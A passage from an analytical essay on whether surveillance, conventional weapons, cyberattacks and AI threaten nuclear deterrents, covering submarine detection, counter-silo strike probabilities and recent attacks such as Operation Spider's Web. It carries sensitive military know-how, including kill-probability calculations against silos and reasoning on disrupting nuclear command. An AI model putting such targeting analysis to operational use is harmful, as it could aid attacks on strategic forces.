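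*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University, makes the strongest case against this view. It examines whether future science and technology will make the oceans transparent, and covers broad areas of science instead of particular weapons because nobody knows which sensors will exist in three decades. The ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* explains that a submarine changes the physical, chemical and biological properties of the water it passes through, disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and, if nuclear-powered, emits radiation. A navy would struggle to hide all of these traces, even if it could hide one.

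*Transparent Oceans?* concludes that by the 2050s even improved countermeasures will reduce the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely". This doesn't directly contradict Stefanick, whose 20-year forecast ends around 2045. They disagree mainly about what comes later, and about whether a navy that detected a submarine could keep following it. The Australian forecast is a judgement about technologies that do not yet exist, and such predictions have a poor record. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes bouts of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, when analysts feared breakthroughs that did not come.

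Recent military exercises offer little public evidence on whether AI-assisted surveillance can track missile submarines. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* reports that Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracks in real time during an anti-submarine drill near Vladivostok in August 2025. The article presents this as an early version of an automated network that China plans to extend across several seas. Such a network requires shared tracks, but the drill does not show that the sensors could find a quiet missile submarine. The Guardian reports a stream of claims about new detection technology, most from China and many speculative.

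### Whose submarines, and where

Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are becoming harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American missile submarines can sail directly from port into tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese boats must pass through channels between islands that American allies and partners control, and the United States and Japan have sensors in those channels. Russian boats can patrol in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk without crossing such a barrier, but Norway and other NATO members can monitor their routes into the Atlantic.

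Chinese submarines have also been noisier. Zhao cites a 2009 US naval intelligence assessment that China's Type 094 missile submarine was louder than a Russian design from the 1970s. Newer versions may be quieter. China and Russia can offset some of these disadvantages by keeping their submarines in bastions, areas near home that their ships, aircraft and attack submarines can defend.

Longer-range missiles make bastions more useful. The JL-2 missile that Zhao describes has a range of 7,200 kilometres and cannot reach the continental United States from China's coastal waters. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, writes that the newer JL-3, with a range of more than 9,000 kilometres, will be able to do so. But that depends on where in those waters it is launched. Seattle is about 8,600 kilometres from the Bohai Gulf in northern China and about 11,000 from the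 submarine base on Hainan Island in the south. If the JL-3's range is close to 9,000 kilometres, submarines near Hainan would still have to move to threaten the American mainland. The Bohai is closer but very shallow.

### The northern flank and the Maritime Strategy

In 1986, the US Navy's Maritime Strategy made attacks on Soviet missile submarines an explicit aim. It called for attack submarines to enter the Soviet bastions and sink missile submarines throughout a war, including while the fighting was still conventional.

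Supporters hoped that the threat would deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe and keep Soviet attack submarines defending the bastions instead of raiding convoys in the Atlantic. If war came, they thought, a shrinking nuclear force might discourage Moscow from escalating. Posen feared it would make escalation more likely. In a later interview with Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, he says that sinking missile submarines would have turned the conventional phase of the war into the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack. Soviet leaders might have used nuclear weapons to warn the United States to back off.

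The danger could have begun before any fighting. Missile submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port, so Posen worried that the US Navy would want to send attack submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis. Moscow would have seen them arrive just as it was sending its own missile submarines out to safety. Posen would instead have relied on NATO's barriers further south and held the attack submarines in reserve. He argues that their existence alone would have kept Soviet submarines at home to guard the bastions.

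Nobody knows who was right. The war never happened, and Posen knows of no thorough search of the Soviet archives for evidence that the strategy deterred Moscow. The Soviet Union did prepare to defend the Barents Sea as a bastion, which suggests that it took the threat seriously.

### Chinese missile submarines in the South China Sea

The United States could threaten Chinese missile submarines in the South China Sea without adopting anything like the Maritime Strategy. During the Cold War, the shipping lanes that mattered most to NATO were far south of the Soviet bastions, but China's most likely bastion is in the South China Sea, where the United States and its allies have important shipping lanes. Zhao argues that American attack submarines sent to protect those lanes would inevitably threaten Chinese missile submarines, even if Washington did not want them to.

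American forces would have good reason to hunt Chinese submarines in a war over Taiwan, because China's attack submarines could sink American aircraft carriers and supply ships. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that China is partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. Its attack submarines share the Hainan base with missile submarines, and the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang worries that the two types may be hard to tell apart underwater. An American captain who unexpectedly met a Chinese submarine might attack it before finding out whether it carried nuclear missiles.

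Beijing would find it just as hard to tell what the Americans were hunting. American officials have given it reasons for suspicion. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it. Zhao found no clear civilian policy on such tracking, although the navy seemed interested in being able to do it. Asia Times reports that a Chinese think tank counted at least 11 American nuclear attack submarines in the South China Sea during 2024. They could have been protecting shipping, gathering intelligence or following missile submarines.

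The United States would struggle to follow all of China's missile submarines. Ellis expects China to have eight Type 094 boats by 2030. Zhao estimates that a fleet of that size could keep two to four at sea, and following them, at five attack submarines each, would take 10 to 20 of America's roughly 50. Stefanick points out that the U.S. Navy would also need its attack submarines to fight the Chinese fleet and protect aircraft carriers.

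Hitting one missile submarine by mistake is much easier than finding them all. Under Stefanick's assumptions, the ten hunters have about a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five missile submarines within 10 days, and about a 99 per cent chance within 60. A captain looking for attack submarines would search different waters and might be less likely to find one. The 10-day chance would rise to about 62 per cent if AI extended sonar range by a fifth, and to about 80 per cent if AI doubled it. Even the incremental improvement Sanchez expects could therefore make an accidental sinking more likely, while a disarming attack would remain far from feasible.

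With two to four missile submarines on patrol, China would lose between a quarter and half of them if one were sunk. It could still retaliate from silos and mobile launchers, so Beijing would have no immediate reason to think it was defenceless. But submarines on patrol rarely transmit, so Chinese leaders might not know for days whether a silent boat had sunk or was hiding. They could also mistake a conventional attack on communications for an attempt to cut off the missile submarines, particularly if China's attack submarines use the same links, as some American experts believe.

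China has already acted on such fears in peacetime. It has repeatedly sent fighters to intercept American patrol aircraft over the South China Sea, and in December 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone there. Some Chinese analysts later said the seizure was meant to stop the drone from doing anything that might threaten missile submarines.

As with the DF-26, better software might help American forces avoid hitting nuclear weapons. But shipping noise and shallow water would make it hard to identify a missile submarine by its sound, and a captain who held fire would risk being attacked, because missile submarines carry torpedoes too. Some Chinese analysts have also proposed arming missile submarines with conventional anti-ship missiles, although this is not government policy. If China did so, even a captain who identified the submarine correctly would have reason to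 sink it because of its anti-ship missiles.

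## Can non-nuclear weapons and cyberattacks disable nuclear forces?

Conventional weapons can destroy most parts of a nuclear force once an attacker has found them. An attack submarine, for example, can sink a missile submarine with an ordinary torpedo. The hardest targets are deep tunnels and missile silos, which are built to survive nearby nuclear explosions. But *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) concludes that two American cruise missiles could destroy a silo about as reliably as a nuclear warhead can.

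### The chance of destroying a silo

The standard calculation uses two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the farthest from the target that a weapon can explode and still destroy it. The circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy, and is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the shots land. If the shots scatter in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance that one of them destroys the target is:

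P = 1 − 0.5^((LR / CEP)²)

Suppose a missile must land within 3 metres of a silo to destroy it. A missile with a CEP of 5 metres has about a 22 per cent chance of doing so, and an attacker would need ten missiles for a 90 per cent chance. With a CEP of 3 metres, each missile has a 50 per cent chance and four are enough.

Accuracy matters more than explosive power. Halving the CEP improves the odds of destroying the target as much as doubling the lethal radius, which takes roughly eight times the explosive. The US government says its precision weapons have a CEP of less than 3 metres. In 2015 an article in a Russian military journal considered direct hits by American cruise missiles with 3-metre accuracy and called the threat illusory.

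Snyder argues that a cruise missile can disable a silo without hitting it directly. A nuclear blast typically disables a silo by shaking the ground, which moves the silo and breaks the missile inside against the cage that holds it. A conventional explosion on the surface is too brief to do this reliably, but a warhead that burrows into the ground before exploding can shake the soil beside the silo violently enough.

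Snyder estimated how much the ground moves in a nuclear explosion just strong enough to destroy the missile, then calculated how close a buried conventional explosion must be to produce the same motion. His measure of ground motion combines peak acceleration with how far the ground shifts, averaged along the silo's length. A Tomahawk, which is fired from ships and submarines, must explode within about 6 metres of the silo wall. Adding the 3-metre radius of a Russian or Chinese silo gives a lethal radius of 8.9 metres. The JASSM, a smaller missile carried by aircraft, has a lethal radius of 5.6 metres.

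The table applies the formula to these figures.

| CEP | Direct hit only (LR 3 m) | JASSM (LR 5.6 m) | Tomahawk (LR 8.9 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 m | 50% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 5 m | 22% | 58% | 89% |
| 10 m | 6% | 20% | 42% |

Snyder estimates that the 90-kiloton warhead on American submarine missiles, with a CEP of 90 metres, has an 89 per cent chance of destroying the same silo. A Tomahawk with a 3-metre CEP has a higher chance. The area within which a Tomahawk hit would destroy the silo is about eight times the area of the silo's cover, so if the defender had armoured the cover, the attacker might do better to aim beside it.

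These results are less certain than they may appear. Details of the springs that protect a missile from shock are secret, and Snyder calls for a detailed computer simulation to check how a silo would respond to such a short jolt. When he changed his assumptions to favour the silo, including a CEP of 4 metres, the Tomahawk's chance of success fell to 80 per cent and the JASSM's to 59 per cent. Cages, wires or a layer of soil might slow an incoming missile enough to protect the silo, though an attacker could use extra missiles to clear them away.

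### Getting the missiles there

The formula also assumes that the missile arrives. A Tomahawk has a range of 1,600 kilometres and flies at roughly the speed of an airliner, so at full range air defences have almost two hours to shoot it down. If an attacker sent two Tomahawks at each of 200 silos and the defenders shot down half of them, about 50 silos would survive. Defenders might also jam satellite navigation. The US Navy says the newest Tomahawk can navigate by comparing the terrain below with stored maps, but its accuracy in that mode is unclear.

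A two-hour flight would also give the silos' owner time to launch the missiles inside. Snyder doubts that Russia can reliably detect American cruise missiles, although hundreds at once would be easier to detect. Leaders who saw them coming would have to choose between risking their silo-based missiles and launching them, which would start a nuclear war over an attack that had so far been conventional.

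Faster weapons would leave the target less time to respond. Acton (2013) reported in *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike* that the Pentagon had long sought non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets "within minutes or hours". The Obama administration suggested they might help against new nuclear powers and anti-satellite weapons. Fetter and Sankaran cite calculations by Cameron Tracy and David Wright that a boost-glide weapon would cover 6,000 kilometres in 19 minutes, compared with 25 for a ballistic missile on its usual path. A ballistic missile on a lower path would be faster than both. The United States considered putting conventional warheads on its Trident submarine missiles but dropped the idea because an opponent might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

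Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, argues that American boost-glide weapons could match nuclear missiles against silos if they are as accurate as their designers intend. They would need to be very accurate because their warheads may be light. Earlier designs for intercontinental gliders carried less than 100 kilograms of explosive, while a Tomahawk carries about 450. If a light warhead had a lethal radius of only 3 metres, a weapon would need a circular error probable (the distance from the target within which half of shots land) of about 1.4 metres for a 95 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Sanchez also points out that the United States did not consider these weapons subject to the limits in New START, a US-Russian arms treaty, so it could add them without giving up any nuclear missiles.

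Russian officials took the threat seriously long before either study. Around 2000, Russian experts told Strobe Talbott, then the US deputy secretary of state, that their calculations suggested American nuclear forces and precision conventional weapons could together destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic arsenal. Since then the conventional weapons have spread to countries with no nuclear arms. Poland, Finland and Australia have the JASSM, and Japan is buying both missiles. A Russian planner who accepts Snyder's figures has to count the missiles of America's allies as a possible threat to silos, even if those allies bought them for other purposes.

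AI adds little to an attack on silos, whose locations are already public. It could help planners route hundreds of cruise missiles around air defences, or help a missile recognise the ground below it when jamming blocks satellite navigation. The number of missiles would still limit the attack, especially in a war where commanders also needed them to strike ships, bridges and airfields.

### Mobile launchers

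*Masters of the Air* (2024), a study of conventional attacks on Russian and Chinese nuclear forces, lists both Russia's road-mobile missiles and its silos as "hard to reach". Mobile launchers are vulnerable to almost any explosion nearby, but it is difficult to get a conventional warhead close enough. A nuclear warhead can land much farther away and still destroy the launcher.

A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead exploding at ground level produces a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch out to about 2 kilometres, according to a standard blast formula that Snyder reproduces. The table assumes that this pressure is enough to overturn a launcher and that a large conventional warhead disables one within 50 metres. It compares the two warheads using the earlier example of a launcher that drives unobserved for ten minutes at 60 kilometres per hour.

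| | 100-kiloton nuclear warhead | Large conventional warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | 12 km² | 0.008 km² |
| Time for a launcher at the centre to drive clear | 2 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Warheads to cover 20 km of road | 6 | 200 |
| Warheads to cover 314 km² of open country | At least 26 | At least 40,000 |

The nuclear warhead covers about 1,500 times as much ground as a conventional one. A conventional attacker therefore has to know where the launcher is almost to the second, or use a weapon that can find the launcher in the last moments of flight. Better surveillance seems likely to help a nuclear attacker first, since a rough position that is useless to a conventional missile could be good enough for a nuclear one.

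This is true of a surprise attack from far away. Pimpale's scenario for a disarming strike in the 2030s relies on nuclear weapons, some fired from submarines near the enemy's coast and arriving in under ten minutes. The essay adds that better guidance would let the attacker use very small nuclear warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, making such an attack easier to contemplate. But smaller warheads would lose much of the nuclear advantage against moving targets, because by the same formula a 1-kiloton warhead covers only about a twentieth as much ground as a 100-kiloton one.

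The conclusion is weaker once a conventional war has begun. American nuclear missiles cannot be retargeted in flight, so tracking a launcher after a missile has been fired at it does not improve the chance of a hit. An armed drone circling nearby can use the tracking data immediately, so continuous tracking would help the drone more than it would help today's nuclear missiles, provided the drone survives the air defences.

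The decision to fire also differs, because a conventional commander may attack any launcher that surveillance finds, while a nuclear attack needs an order from the president and a willingness to start a nuclear war. Surveillance far too patchy for a disarming nuclear strike could still let conventional forces destroy several of China's DF-26 launchers a day. According to RUSI's *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power*, commercial satellites and AI data processing could make long-range conventional strike much cheaper over the next decade. That might put it within reach of European states acting without American help.

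### Bombers and submarines in port

Ordinary conventional weapons can disable a bomber parked in the open. If a missile disables an aircraft by exploding within 15 metres of it, even one with a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 metres has a 79 per cent chance of success. A small drone can also disable a bomber by flying into a fuel tank, as Ukraine showed in 2025. An attacker needs about one weapon for each aircraft, or fewer if the aircraft are parked close together.

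Bombers can escape an attack if their crews have time to take off. An hour's warning of a cruise missile is enough, but drones launched from close to the airfield might arrive within minutes, before anyone on the base knew about them. AI could guide such drones to particular parts of an aircraft when jamming cuts off their operators, so an attacker would need fewer of them.

Submarines in port are nearly as exposed. A hole in the hull or damage to the missile hatches could keep one from sailing for months, so an attacker would not have to sink it. Several cruise missiles per boat might do enough damage. By Zhao's earlier estimate, a Chinese fleet of eight missile submarines could keep two to four at sea, so a successful raid on the ports could disable half the fleet or more without the use of underwater sensors.

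Both kinds of attack work best at the start of a war, before bombers have dispersed and submarines have sailed. This gives a nuclear-armed country a reason to disperse its bombers and send its submarines to sea early in a crisis.

### Radars, satellites and command posts

Early-warning radars have to stand in the open, and their antennas are much more fragile than a silo. A few accurate missiles could disable a radar, and rebuilding it could take years.

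How quickly an attacker can destroy a satellite depends on its orbit. A missile launched from the ground can reach a satellite in low orbit within minutes. Many early-warning satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, which a missile would take hours to reach, so the owner would have time to notice and perhaps move the satellite. Jamming or a laser works at once but may have only a temporary effect. Because there are so few early-warning satellites in high orbit, an attacker would need only a handful of successful shots to disable them.

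Command posts vary more than other nuclear targets. Some are ordinary buildings that one bomb could wreck, some travel in aircraft or vehicles, and some are buried. The United States has built special bombs to attack the buried ones. The National Academies' *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) describes the GBU-28, a 5,000-pound bomb made to reach underground Iraqi command centres. It carries only 630 pounds of explosive because most of its weight is in the casing that drives it into the ground.

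No conventional bomb can destroy much deeper targets. Plesch (2024) estimates that even the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, one of the largest American bombs, can destroy targets only about 35 metres away through rock. China has reportedly dug tunnels for its missile forces under hundreds of metres of granite. Even one large nuclear warhead might not destroy these tunnels, and an attacker might need several nuclear penetrators striking the same point.

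Plesch asks whether the attacker would need to destroy the whole structure or could just block the entrances. Missiles behind a collapsed entrance are useless until someone digs them out, and a bunker without antennas cannot send orders. China could respond by digging more exits and hiding them. Blocking a tunnel would leave its missiles intact, so the attacker would have to keep striking the entrances to keep the missiles trapped. Chinese leaders would know that digging was bringing the missiles closer to use.

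### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A cyberattack could disrupt nuclear command without destroying anything. An intruder might delay an order, feed false data to a warning centre, or shut down the power and cooling that a command post needs. Governments reveal little about how well they protect these systems, so outsiders cannot estimate the chance of success the way Snyder did for attacks on silos.

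Spying on a network looks like preparing to attack it because both begin the same way. An intruder has to get in, gain a trusted user's access rights, and hide a way to return. After that, a spy copies messages, while an attacker blocks or alters them. Unlike a satellite, which can photograph a silo but not destroy it, a spy inside a command network may be able to disable the network minutes after receiving a new order.

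Officials who discover the intruder have little evidence of motive and will probably rely on what they already believed about the country responsible. In peacetime they may assume espionage. During a war in which they have just lost radars and launchers, they are more likely to suspect an attack on their deterrent. Yet the intruder may have been checking whether their country was preparing to use nuclear weapons, information that could calm a crisis. Removing the intruder would not end the worry, because nobody can prove there is not a second one.

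An intruder can also get into a nuclear system by accident. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* notes that China's conventional and nuclear missile forces share command networks and early-warning systems. If American operators break into a Chinese network to stop conventional missiles from firing, and the same computers carry orders for nuclear missiles, they have entered a nuclear command system, possibly without knowing it. Malicious software can also spread by itself. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, infected unrelated computers in many countries.

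Attackers cannot test cyberweapons properly. Engineers can fire a missile at a copy of a silo, but a cyberweapon depends on details of the target's software that the attacker may only partly know. Testing the weapon on the real network risks revealing it, which would allow the defender to fix the weakness it exploits. Routine updates might also disable the weapon without the attacker noticing. Even during the attack, silence on the network would not prove that the weapon had worked, because a nuclear force may be silent by choice or may already have its orders.

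A president who relied on a cyberattack in a planned disarming strike would have to risk several cities on a tool that nobody had ever used against the real target. The secrecy of cyber tools also raises the risk of inadvertent escalation. The country under threat cannot see its opponent's tools, count them or watch them being tested, so it has little reassurance that they don't work.

### What AI models can do in 2026

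AI may make intrusion cheaper and faster by finding software flaws and carrying out long attacks with little human help. Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that newer models performed better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend implied.

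AI agents could also make accidental intrusion more likely. An agent ordered to break into an air-defence network might reach it through a supplier that also serves nuclear forces. The commander who gave the order might never learn the route it took, and the other side would have no reason to believe the intrusion was accidental.

An AI model that could take over a simulated corporate network might still fail against a nuclear command system. Parts of that system may run on old or custom-built equipment, and the public code used to train the model will contain much less about such equipment. Those parts may also have no internet connection, so someone might have to carry the malicious software inside or plant it in equipment before delivery.

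Failure also does more damage to an attacker's chances, because it can alert the defenders. Suppose an AI tool succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts. An attacker who can try ten times without being noticed has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the chance may stay near 30 per cent. AISI's finding is good evidence that AI models are getting better at cyber tasks, but only weak evidence that anyone could use a current model to disable a nuclear force. Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws, and they have the advantage of testing on the real system.

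### Redundancy, separation and delegation

Redundancy is the most general defence. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of cutting each channel that carries launch orders, its chance of cutting all of them is about 51 per cent with three channels and 26 per cent with six. This works only if the channels are different. Six radio links that use the same flawed software could all fail together, so a mixture of landlines, satellites, aircraft and low-frequency radio gives better protection.

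Fetter and Sankaran expect that large constellations in low orbit could replace the few satellites that now provide warning and nuclear communications. An attacker able to destroy 20 satellites could eliminate a system of four, but only 4 per cent of a system of 500. The large constellation would still need protection from cyberattacks, since its satellites would probably all run similar software.

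Governments can also keep nuclear and conventional systems separate. An intruder in a conventional network is then unlikely to end up in a nuclear one, and a strike on a conventional command post does not disrupt nuclear orders. But the state has to pay for two networks, and a deliberate attacker can tell which one carries the nuclear orders. Separation is worthwhile if the main danger is an accident, but less attractive to a government that fears a disarming strike.

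The last defence is to arrange for retaliation even if the leadership is dead or out of contact. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the captains of the country's missile submarines, who would open them if the government had been destroyed. A state can also authorise senior officers in advance to launch under certain conditions. An attacker then gains little by killing the leaders or cutting their communications.

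However, delegating launch authority makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely, and entanglement adds to that risk. If officers may launch once they lose contact with the capital, a conventional strike on a shared communications centre, or malware that spread further than intended, could leave the nuclear decision to people who know very little about what has happened. Requiring a long delay and separate evidence of nuclear explosions before officers may launch would reduce that danger.

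## What has happened when conventional attacks hit nuclear-related targets?

No two nuclear powers have fought a war on the scale Talmadge imagined. But since 2024 several countries have used conventional weapons against an opponent's nuclear forces or sites connected with them. None of these attacks led to nuclear use. They were also small, so how much we can learn from them about a larger war depends on who attacked, what the weapons hit, and how much the defender lost.

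### Russia's early-warning radars, May 2024

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian radar stations built to detect incoming ballistic missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) dates the attack at Armavir, east of Crimea, to 22 May. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of Armavir's two radars, which according to RFE/RL have a range of about 6,000 kilometres. The other station, at Orsk near Kazakhstan, was about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Images showed signs of fire around the station but no damage to the radar. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described the Armavir strike as apparently the first of its kind.

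A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. This is barely plausible for Armavir. Acton calculated that the station covered a narrow sector that included Crimea, where it could probably detect the American ballistic missiles Ukraine had recently received. But those missiles were already getting past Russian defences while the radar was working. Orsk faces the Middle East and western China, and Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, sees no direct military benefit in attacking it. The attack on Armavir therefore looks incidental in Acton's sense, while the attack on Orsk remains unexplained. Neither author mentions AI.

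Acton thought the damage to Russia's warning system was probably modest, because other sensors overlap with the radars. He was more concerned that Russian leaders might expect Ukraine to hit more radars, or suspect that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated within days that the United States might have known about the attacks or even directed them. On 3 June Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to stop Ukraine. The United States had already officially told Kyiv that it was concerned.

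Russian doctrine allowed for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems, such as this one. But Acton thought nuclear use was unlikely because it would be so disproportionate. He thought Russia was more likely to make nuclear threats or raise its forces' alert level to deter further attacks. When he wrote, on 6 June, Russia did not appear to have responded.

### Operation Spider's Web, June 2025

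A year later Ukraine attacked the nuclear-capable bombers themselves. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing the operation and smuggled drones and explosives into Russia. Trucks carried 117 drones towards five air bases in wooden containers whose roofs opened by remote control. On 1 June the drones flew out and attacked four of the bases. The explosives meant for the fifth, Ukrainka, went off on the way. Reuters' *Trump envoy says risk levels 'going way up'* (2025) reported that some targets were up to 4,300 kilometres from the front.

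Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them beyond repair. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* goes further, saying that they destroyed more than 40. A senior NATO official gave a much lower figure of 10 to 13 destroyed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). American officials also gave a much lower figure, which *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports alongside Liang's own count.

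| Source | Destroyed | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | Most of the 41 aircraft hit | The rest of the 41 |
| CSIS | More than 40 | Not given |
| NATO official, in Novaya Gazeta Europe | 10 to 13 | About 30 more |
| US officials, in Liang | About 10 | Not given |
| Liang | About 12 | Not given |
| Janes | 12 | 2 confirmed, 8 possible |

The figure of 12 aircraft has the best support. Janes matched video of the attack to satellite images and identified seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and a cargo plane, the same aircraft that Liang lists. The losses at each base also add up to 12. The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* reports satellite images of seven wrecked bombers at Belaya in Siberia, and Janes finds the other five aircraft at Olenya in the far north.

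Russia lost roughly 13 per cent of its Tu-95MS bombers, based on an uncertain estimate that it had about 52 before the attack. There is no evidence that it lost any Tu-160s, its other type of heavy bomber. The attack did not hit its silos, mobile launchers or submarines.

Ukraine had an obvious conventional military reason to attack. The NATO official said the destroyed aircraft had launched more than 3,000 of the cruise missiles Russia had fired at Ukraine. One video shows a drone flying beneath a cruise missile already mounted on a bomber's wing. The same aircraft can carry nuclear missiles, so destroying them necessarily reduced Russia's nuclear force too.

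This is also the only recent case with a documented claim about AI, and the claim comes from the attacker. Pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine's security service says that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and set off their warheads automatically at the target. Janes notes that the control software could fly to stored waypoints by itself, something autopilots have long done without AI. Recognising a bomber and steering into it would be more impressive, but Ukraine has not said how many drones did so or whether they destroyed anything. Ukraine did not need AI to find the bombers, which were parked in the open at known bases.

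Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said the risk of escalation was "going way up" because nobody can be sure how a country will react to an attack on its nuclear forces. Russia's defence ministry admitted that several aircraft had caught fire but said it had repelled the attacks elsewhere. Moscow then struck Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay reposted by Kritik Bakis. The essay says Russia made no new overt nuclear threats, although it had declared in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Russia did disperse many of its bombers during 2025.

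### India and Pakistan in 2025, Israel in 2026

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed either attack with a nuclear strike, but India had that option when it fought Pakistan in May 2025. The essay calls that fighting their most serious conventional conflict since 1999, with each side striking deep inside the other's territory. On 10 May, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

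Pakistan's military said that day that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister soon denied that any meeting had taken place. The announcement may have been a warning to India, an appeal for other governments to step in, or the result of confusion. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The United States helped arrange it, and China also claims some credit.

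It is unclear whether this case fits the entanglement argument. An air base near a nuclear headquarters is only loosely a dual-use target, but a Pakistani general might have worried more about where the next missile would land than about the damage already done. Fear of nuclear war probably shortened the fighting by giving outside powers a reason to intervene. If so, the quiet ending does not mean there was little danger.

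In March 2026, during its war with Israel and the United States, Iran targeted the Dimona reactor, which makes plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons. Losing the reactor would affect Israel's ability to make more plutonium, but not its existing weapons. Israeli officials said nothing that sounded like a nuclear threat. The essay does not report any role for AI in the Iranian attack or in the fighting between India and Pakistan.

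### The sceptics' case

Russia's restraint is consistent with the argument Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council make in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), that entanglement is an unconvincing path to nuclear war. They say proponents of the entanglement theory rarely explain why a leader would choose to launch, and that most implicitly assume a state will use its nuclear weapons rather than lose them.

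Kroenig and Massa call this a false dilemma. A government that fears for its arsenal can negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, disperse its missiles, or put nuclear forces on alert as a warning. Launching a nuclear attack is the riskiest choice, because the United States could survive it and reply with a devastating strike. In their North Korean example, an American bomber flying near the peninsula is very unlikely to be starting a disarming attack, and Kim Jong Un would make such an attack far more likely if he responded with nuclear weapons.

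Acton agrees with much of this. He too considers nuclear use an unlikely response, and Acton (2018) reports that China and Russia worry that a nuclear reply to a non-nuclear first strike would not be credible. But he fears an opponent would misread some of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list, such as dispersing missiles. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could increase the risk of an accident, and say this may deserve more study. They mainly deny that entanglement would lead a government to choose nuclear war, while Acton also worries about how a government could end up much closer to one.

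Their argument also leaves out misinterpreted warning, in which officials misread an attack on their sensors without fearing for their own nuclear weapons.

Kroenig and Massa also consider a limited nuclear strike of the kind that Talmadge thinks China might see as its least bad option. A small strike frightens an opponent mainly because more could follow. They argue that only a country with a secure force can make that threat credibly, and that a country with a vulnerable force would invite the disarming attack it feared. This is a strong objection if a force stays either secure or vulnerable throughout a war, but in a long war it could be secure in the first week and vulnerable by the fourth. Its owner would then have a reason to strike early, while the threat of further strikes was still credible. A limited strike could therefore seem better than waiting, even if it were unwise.

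They also noted that in 2021 China's missile units did not routinely have nuclear warheads, and that the country had no robust early-warning system and promised not to use nuclear weapons first. They saw little sign that China planned to launch pre-emptively. Parts of this are out of date, since China is now developing a launch-on-warning posture. The no-first-use promise is also less clear than it sounds. Logan (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cites Chinese experts and retired officials who have publicly argued that conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces could or should justify a nuclear response. But authoritative Chinese military texts discuss only threatening nuclear use, not carrying it out, after conventional attacks on targets such as major cities or the Three Gorges Dam, and the only nuclear campaign they describe is retaliation.

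Kroenig and Massa ask Western readers to put themselves in the other side's position by considering the nuclear-capable bombers that Russia often flies near NATO countries. It would be hard to find a serious analyst who thinks a president should respond with a nuclear strike. In a 2024 article, Acton suggests imagining how Americans would react if someone attacked one of their early-warning radars. Kroenig and Massa doubt that the first Trump administration's threat of a nuclear response to such an attack was credible, and think Washington should reconsider it. Acton's comparison is closer to entanglement because it involves an attack, while a bomber patrol does not destroy anything.

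They also point out that if radar detects a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres per hour, the country under threat has six minutes to identify it, reach its leaders, decide and launch. Many American aircraft are stealthy and would give even less warning. Such short warning is a good reason to doubt that anyone would launch a nuclear weapon because of one approaching aircraft, but it matters less in a campaign where leaders lose launchers and radars over several days and have time to think.

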